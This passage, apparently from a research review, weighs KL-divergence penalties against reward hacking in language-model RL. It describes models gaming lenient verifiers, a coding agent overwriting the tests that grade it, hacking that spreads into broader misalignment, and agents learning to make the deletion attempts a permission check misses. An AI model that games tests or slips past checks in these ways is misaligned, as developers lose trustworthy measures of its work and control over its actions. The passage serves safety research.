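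Actual training can depart from this baseline in either direction. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. After training on the checker's reward, the share fell to 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and rose to 16 per cent when the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them. The difference arises because the problems share weights, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes the model less likely to give it on others, while accepting it makes the model more likely to do so. The increase to 16 per cent was within the range of error, but at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs.

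*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar increase with GRPO. Over short runs of 320 sampled responses, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. By the end, almost all accepted answers were wrong, up from 56 per cent at the start. The exact KL-regularised optimum would not have changed the share of accepted answers that were wrong on each prompt.

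For a coding agent, the usual KL coefficients are probably too small to prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes an environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that evaluate its code. If the reference model did this once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always did it would have a divergence of 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.007 in reward at $\beta = 0.001$. $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.07 for the penalty to outweigh a gain of 0.5 in reward, and an honest solution that was equally unlikely under the reference would then receive the same penalty.

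Few experiments vary the ordinary KL penalty in coding or tool-use tasks and measure hacking at each setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) measures hacking in a suitable way, training four models on programming problems with a lenient evaluator and using a strict one only to audit the results. But its two training settings start from different checkpoints, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a penalty. A controlled test would change only $\beta$ and apply the strict evaluator to every run.

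The clearest favourable evidence comes from chat models. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but increased the model's win rate, as expected if the weaker penalty had let the policy exploit the reward model. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises large gradients, which favours solutions where the reward changes little when the model's parameters change. This method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments and prevented models from exploiting an AI judge in mathematics tasks.

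*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's next-token predictions on the prompt and leaves the response unrestricted. Hacking stayed below 3 per cent on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100 per cent, and accuracy on the real task was as good or better. The outcome bound can't explain this result, because prompt tokens are not actions and contribute nothing to the trajectory KL. The researchers attribute the effect to how the model represents the task. The result therefore supports a use of KL divergence other than limiting how far the agent's behaviour can move.

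### One safeguard among several

One can accept most of these criticisms and still use the KL penalty. It doesn't require a list of harmful actions, and it can prevent severe failures even when another method does better, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation. Under Cohen and colleagues' theorem, it also remains possible that a tight enough limit on lifetime KL divergence would work, though that limit might also prevent useful learning.

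On this view, the penalty only has to reduce the burden on other safeguards, some of which improve the reward. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to their checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. They recommend first fixing the checker's errors on wrong answers that the model already gives on many problems. Developers can also monitor training and penalise attempts in which they detect hacking, one of the approaches that *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares.

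Other safeguards are meant to stop hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three that worked in a 2025 study by Anthropic using its own production coding environments: preventing the hacking, training on more varied safety examples, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable in that setting. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models hacked consistently but showed broader misalignment only in some runs and tests.

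If safeguards fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose a limit of 1 nat keeps the probability of an attempted deletion below 5.9 per cent, and a permission check blocks 99 per cent of attempts. The probability of a successful deletion is then below 0.06 per cent. Training can break that independence. If only successful attempts earn reward, the agent will learn to make the kinds of attempt that the check misses, and the 1 per cent failure rate the developer measured beforehand will no longer apply.
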